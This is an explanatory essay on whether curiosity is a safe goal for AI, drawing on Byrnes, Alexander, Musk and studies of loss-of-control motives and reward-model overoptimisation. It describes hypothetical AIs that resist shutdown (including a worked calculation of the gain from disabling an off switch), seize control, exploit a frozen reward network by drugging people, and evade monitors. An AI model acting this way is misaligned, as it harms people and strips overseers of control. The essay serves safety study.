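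### Whether the interest would last

Suppose a household robot's owner eats toast on 70% of mornings and cereal on the rest, at random. Once the robot knows these odds, breakfast still gives it 0.88 bits of surprise on average but no information gain. If its reward measures learning well, the robot can therefore lose interest in people whose habits it has learned. A reward for surprise would instead draw it to the television, which is less predictable.

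Alexander makes a similar point with rats. Scientists have occasionally set up colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

Musk's best reply is that humanity changes. A civilisation that produces new science, art and disputes offers more to learn than what one person eats for breakfast, and each discovery about it may raise further questions. How long the AI stays interested then depends on how often people do things it can't predict. But Musk imagines a future with a million times as much artificial intelligence as biological intelligence. AIs would presumably produce most of the new ideas in that future, and people would account for very little of what was left to learn.

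Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, replies that the question of where humanity is going is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Alexander similarly imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and empties the solar system to be sure of the answer. This objection works against an AI that values accurate predictions, because emptying the world makes it easier to predict, just as a robot rewarded for accuracy shuts itself in a dark cupboard. The objection is weaker against an AI that values learning, because it would soon have nothing left to learn from an empty solar system.

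### Interest without concern

Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity seldom benefits the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. It might also want to compare the two by letting half of humanity flourish and using the other half as a control group.

The formulas for curiosity support this objection, because none of them includes a term for the welfare of whatever is being studied. A robot that shuts a door to see what the cat does gets the same information gain whether the cat is amused or terrified. Some supporters of curiosity expect that a curious AI would discover the importance of empathy by dealing with people. It could learn that people value empathy and predict when they will show it, but a reward for better predictions doesn't require the AI to value empathy itself.

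Patel gave two examples of the same gap. People try to understand the universe, but they don't try to expand the territory of chimpanzees. Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but instead set up protected zones for them. But some people care about chimpanzees as well as being curious about them, so the zones are poor evidence of what curiosity does alone. A protected zone is also much less than the growing human civilisation Musk hopes for. Patel's other example was the physicists who worked for Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. They had to seek the truth about physics, but this didn't stop them from serving those governments.

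### Cheaper things to study

Musk compares people with rocks and finds people more interesting. An AI deciding what to do with the Earth would have to compare people with everything else it could make from the same material and energy. Suppose that keeping a city going for a year uses 100 units of energy, and that the AI learns 50 units of information from the city but only 1 from a barren moon. It would prefer the city to the moon. But if it could learn 500 units by spending the same energy on simulations, an AI that cared only about learning would cut off the city's energy.

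Alexander thinks something like this is likely. The AI might dissect a few thousand people, work out the basic principles and then run simulations. If detailed simulations took too much computing power, it could use crude ones, like the video game *SimCity*, where residents have little more than preferences about traffic. Musk told Patel that variety matters as well as quantity, so a few more copies of one robot would not make up for losing humanity. Mowshowitz asks why the AI wouldn't then make its robots different from each other.

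An AI would need to check its simulations against real people, at least until the simulations were accurate, and nobody knows how long that would take. This gives the AI a reason to keep some people for a while, but not to keep eight billion or to let them live as they like. The hopeful argument therefore gives a curious AI little more than a reason not to destroy humanity before studying it.

### Getting the curiosity that was intended

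Even if curiosity were a safe goal, developers would still have to instill it in the AI. Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity in training, uncovering Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to the icy moons of Neptune. Its behaviour fits the goal its developers intended, but it also fits other goals. The AI may be curious only about things that already exist, in which case it might forbid people to have children because children would complicate its study. Or it may be drawn to complexity as information theory defines it, and prefer random noise to people. This is the same problem as with the robot that learned to clear all cups from tables instead of only dirty ones, but far more is at stake.

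Alexander also thinks that mistakes are easier to correct with an AI trained to follow orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and then order it to stop if it began dissecting people, but could not do this with an AI that valued only curiosity.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes an early failure at xAI. The company's language model, Grok, had instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk tried unsuccessfully to fix this by changing the instructions, and complained that the problem lay deeper in the model. The episode shows how poorly developers can control a model's values. It is weaker evidence about curiosity, because the instruction concerned which claims to make, not wanting to learn.

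When Patel asked how xAI would keep Grok truthful, Musk talked about testing its inventions against physical reality and building tools to trace its errors to their source. These methods could help make Grok honest about physics, but they don't add curiosity to its reward. Patel also objected that an AI could get the physics right and still deceive people about what it was doing.

### Curiosity as a reason to seek control

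The hopeful argument starts from the premise that an AI has to exist to understand the universe. Critics see the danger in that same premise, because an AI with almost any goal has reasons to keep running, acquire resources and prevent people from changing that goal. This tendency is called instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off.

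Byrnes applies this to LeCun's proposed agent, whose built-in costs include hunger, pain and a drive to explore. If the agent wants a full battery and people might not recharge it, it has a reason to charm them or, better, to make sure it can recharge without asking. If it wants to avoid pain, it has a reason to gain power over anyone who might hurt it or fail to protect it. If it is curious, it has a reason to get into a position where it no longer needs people's permission, because they might not give it enough new and interesting things to do.

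A small calculation shows how strong the last incentive can be. Suppose a robot earns a steady curiosity reward of 2 points per step, with γ = 0.99. If nobody interferes, the reward is worth 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200 points. If there is a 1% chance at each step that someone will stop the robot for good, it is worth

2/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 100.5

The robot can therefore gain about 100 points by making sure nobody can stop it. With a curiosity term a tenth as large, it would gain only about 10, so disabling the switch might not be worth the effort or the risk of getting caught. But if disabling the switch takes no effort and carries no risk, any positive gain is enough to make it worthwhile.

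The calculation assumes that the robot can foresee the interruption and plans for future reward. A trained policy may do neither, since training on a reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will want that reward. The assumption is more plausible for LeCun's agent, which is supposed to search for plans with the lowest predicted cost.

### Removing the drives or treating the AI well

Byrnes gives two reasons why leaving hunger, pain and curiosity out of the AI isn't enough to fix the problem. First, the AI may need curiosity to learn at all, at least early in training. Second, goals that nobody would want to leave out, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentive. In the calculation above, the 2 points per step could just as well be a task reward.

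Another reply is that people have these drives too and can still be excellent colleagues, so an AI that people never starved or hurt would have no reason to turn on them. Byrnes answers that people also have drives towards kindness, friendship and following norms. A sociopath feels hunger, pain and curiosity like anyone else, but being treated kindly doesn't make him kind. He may act kindly to win someone's trust and stop when it no longer benefits him. Good treatment could still make conflict less likely, since an AI with plenty to explore gains less by seizing more, but this protects people only as long as they can offer it more than it could take.

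### Built-in kindness and guardrails

LeCun's design includes social drives. The agent is meant to find praise and human company rewarding, feel good when people nearby are happy, and find their pain unpleasant.

Byrnes describes how such drives might work. People watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. A neural network learns to predict the scores, and the designers then freeze the network and build it into the agent.

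The agent could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them endless heroin, until they were delirious and kept thanking it. Byrnes doesn't claim it would certainly do this, but he sees no strong reason why it wouldn't. It might also discover that films of happy people raise the score, start making its own, and find that certain strange textures raise it even more. Freezing the network doesn't correct its mistakes, and the agent has an incentive to look for them. The part of the agent that predicts future costs can also be wrong about situations unlike any it has met.

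If the separate "guardrail" costs in LeCun's later design act as hard limits, no amount of curiosity can outweigh them. But a guardrail against hurting people has to detect when a person is being hurt, so it depends on the same kind of network and can fail in the same way.

A defender could say that LeCun's paper was an early sketch in which every part needed more work, and that the existence of kind people proves the problem can be solved. Byrnes replies by comparing the paper to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species, with only a few vague sentences on whether the species would care about people. He thinks nobody should treat that question as one more detail to fill in later, and that work on the plan should stop until someone has an answer. The comparison is fair for an agent as capable as the one LeCun has in mind, but much less so for today's small experiments with robots in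 mazes.

### The burning house

An AI that cares about people can still have conflicting motives. Byrnes imagines that he is in a burning house and an AI could rescue him. It cares about his welfare, but it is also very curious about what people do and say when they are on fire, so it hesitates.

Byrnes worries about whether the AI would try to rescue him at all, whereas the critic who raised the unnoticed fire hose worried about how well it would carry out the rescue.

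A reward for surprise would make this conflict worse because the AI would rarely see someone on fire. If it expected to see this only once in a million situations, the sight would carry about 20 bits of surprise. A reward for information gain could also be high, since the AI would have had few chances to learn about such scenes. A designer could rank the person's safety above any amount of curiosity, as the C-MORE method does with health. This would resolve the conflict in this case if the AI measured safety correctly.

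### A field of reward function design

Byrnes doesn't think anyone knows which reward function would make a highly capable agent care about people, and he wants researchers to treat the question as a field of its own. He uses the board game Othello to show how much depends on the reward function. An agent that gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing learns to win. If the designer swaps the two signs, the same program becomes very good at losing. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and that the rest is about how to maximise it.

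Byrnes sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where many researchers study how the brain learns from reward and very few study the innate drives that determine what is rewarding. Those drives at least sometimes lead people to be compassionate and follow norms, so learning how they work might suggest a reward function for AI. Curiosity and reward shaping would both belong to the field, but he thinks it needs new ideas.

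Someone who discussed the proposal with Byrnes objected that a powerful agent will push any single number to extremes, however cleverly its designers choose it. Safety would then also depend on the training environment, limits on what the agent can do and tools for inspecting it. This objection seems right and is compatible with the proposal, since Byrnes calls reward design an essential piece of a larger puzzle. On a smaller scale, sensible-looking rewards also produced unwanted behaviour in the experiments with reset buttons and noisy televisions.

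### How curious language models are

Most of this argument is about agents that learn mainly from a reward function. Today's language models learn first by predicting text, and most never train with a curiosity term in their reward. Byrnes expects agents that learn mainly from reward to be much harder to make safe. A language model might still explore where it shouldn't, perhaps because it learned to imitate curious people or because exploring helped with its training tasks.

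Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, published in November, tested 13 models for this, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They count curiosity as a "misaligned motive" when it leads a model to explore beyond its task or its authorised scope. They measured it in two ways:

- In 200 ambiguous requests, they counted how often the model asked for clarification.
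- In 150 multiple-choice questions, they counted how often it chose to explore something unknown at a cost to safety.

Each model's curiosity score is the average of the two rates. Models generally scored lower on curiosity than on the other four motives: self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy. Many scored around 0.5 or higher on the last two. The researchers retrained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, to correct every motive with a score above 0.3, and curiosity wasn't among them.

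These results are mildly reassuring, but the score combines asking for clarification with taking dangerous options, which are very different behaviors. A model that asks for clarification on 60% of ambiguous requests and never takes a dangerous option would get a curiosity score of 0.30, the same as a model that never asks and takes the dangerous option 60% of the time. The first model is behaving well, since asking which of two files to delete is better than guessing. How often a model takes dangerous options is what matters for safety, and that rate would be more informative by itself. It also comes from multiple-choice questions, so it measures what a model selects, not what it would do with real access to a forbidden file.

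Huang and colleagues combine curiosity with four other motives into one score, then multiply it by scores for dangerous capabilities and for evading monitors. Across the 13 models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the models did something dangerous undetected in simulated tests. This is good evidence for the overall score, but it doesn't show that curiosity contributed to the correlation, because curiosity is only one of the five motives in one of the three factors.

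Three Qwen models had average scores for misaligned motives that were 18% to 33% higher when they reasoned before answering. The largest effect was on favouring AI over people, so it is unclear how much reasoning affects curiosity.

### Turning curiosity into caution

A curiosity signal marks what is unfamiliar to an agent, and a designer can use it to restrain the agent. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does this for a common way of improving a language model's answers. The model writes N answers to a question, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring answer.

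More answers should give a better chance of finding a good one. But with hundreds to choose from, the program increasingly picks strange answers that the reward model overrates, and accuracy falls. Yu and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty:

cautious score = reward model's score − λ × ‖predictor − target‖²

The last term is almost the formula for Random Network Distillation with its sign reversed, and λ sets its weight. The predictor is trained on ordinary answers to predict features from inside the reward model. This training happens once, in advance, so the predictor doesn't have to keep up with an exploring agent.

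In one arithmetic problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, David does a quarter as much and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. A long, confident answer got the wrong result because it calculated Raymond's amount as half of David's instead of half of Sarah's. The reward model ranked this answer first out of 1,000, but with the penalty it fell to 996th. The penalty also moved a short, correct answer to another question from 976th to first.

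Yu and colleagues tested the method on a small language model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of questions the model got right when the program chose from 512 answers, and the best result when the reward model chose alone from any number of answers.

| Test | Reward model, best number of answers | Reward model, 512 answers | Reward model and penalty, 512 | Penalty alone, 512 |
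|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions, so its success on the other tests is encouraging. The penalty worked better without the reward model on both, which suggests that the reward model's scores did more harm than good there. Some of the gain may come from formatting. The wrong answer about laundry didn't present its result in the required form, and a predictor trained on ordinary answers can detect that without being able to do arithmetic.

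Accuracy depended heavily on what the predictor learned to copy. On GSM8K with 512 answers, accuracy reached at most 74.9% when the predictor copied a network with random weights, as in the original curiosity method, compared with 81.0% when it copied the reward model's features. A more elaborate predictor that copied the features more closely did slightly worse than a simple one, because it also copied them well for unusual answers. Yu and colleagues suggest that, similarly, attempts to use curiosity as a reward for language models have had mixed results because the curiosity network started from scratch instead of building on features a model had already learned.

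This penalty would also count against an original proof, since an unfamiliar answer can be correct. *ExTra* instead rewards novelty, but only in answers that a program has confirmed to be correct. The two methods are compatible, because novelty is worth rewarding when a reliable check can reject bad ideas, and worth penalising when the only check is a model that can mistakenly give unusual answers high scores.

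The frozen network in Byrnes's example is a judge of that kind. A penalty for unfamiliar input might lower the score of a film with strange textures before the agent became attached to it. But Yu and colleagues' program only chooses among 512 answers that a language model wrote. A capable agent could search deliberately for something that gets too high a score from the network and is familiar to the predictor. Their experiments don't test whether the penalty would work against such a search.
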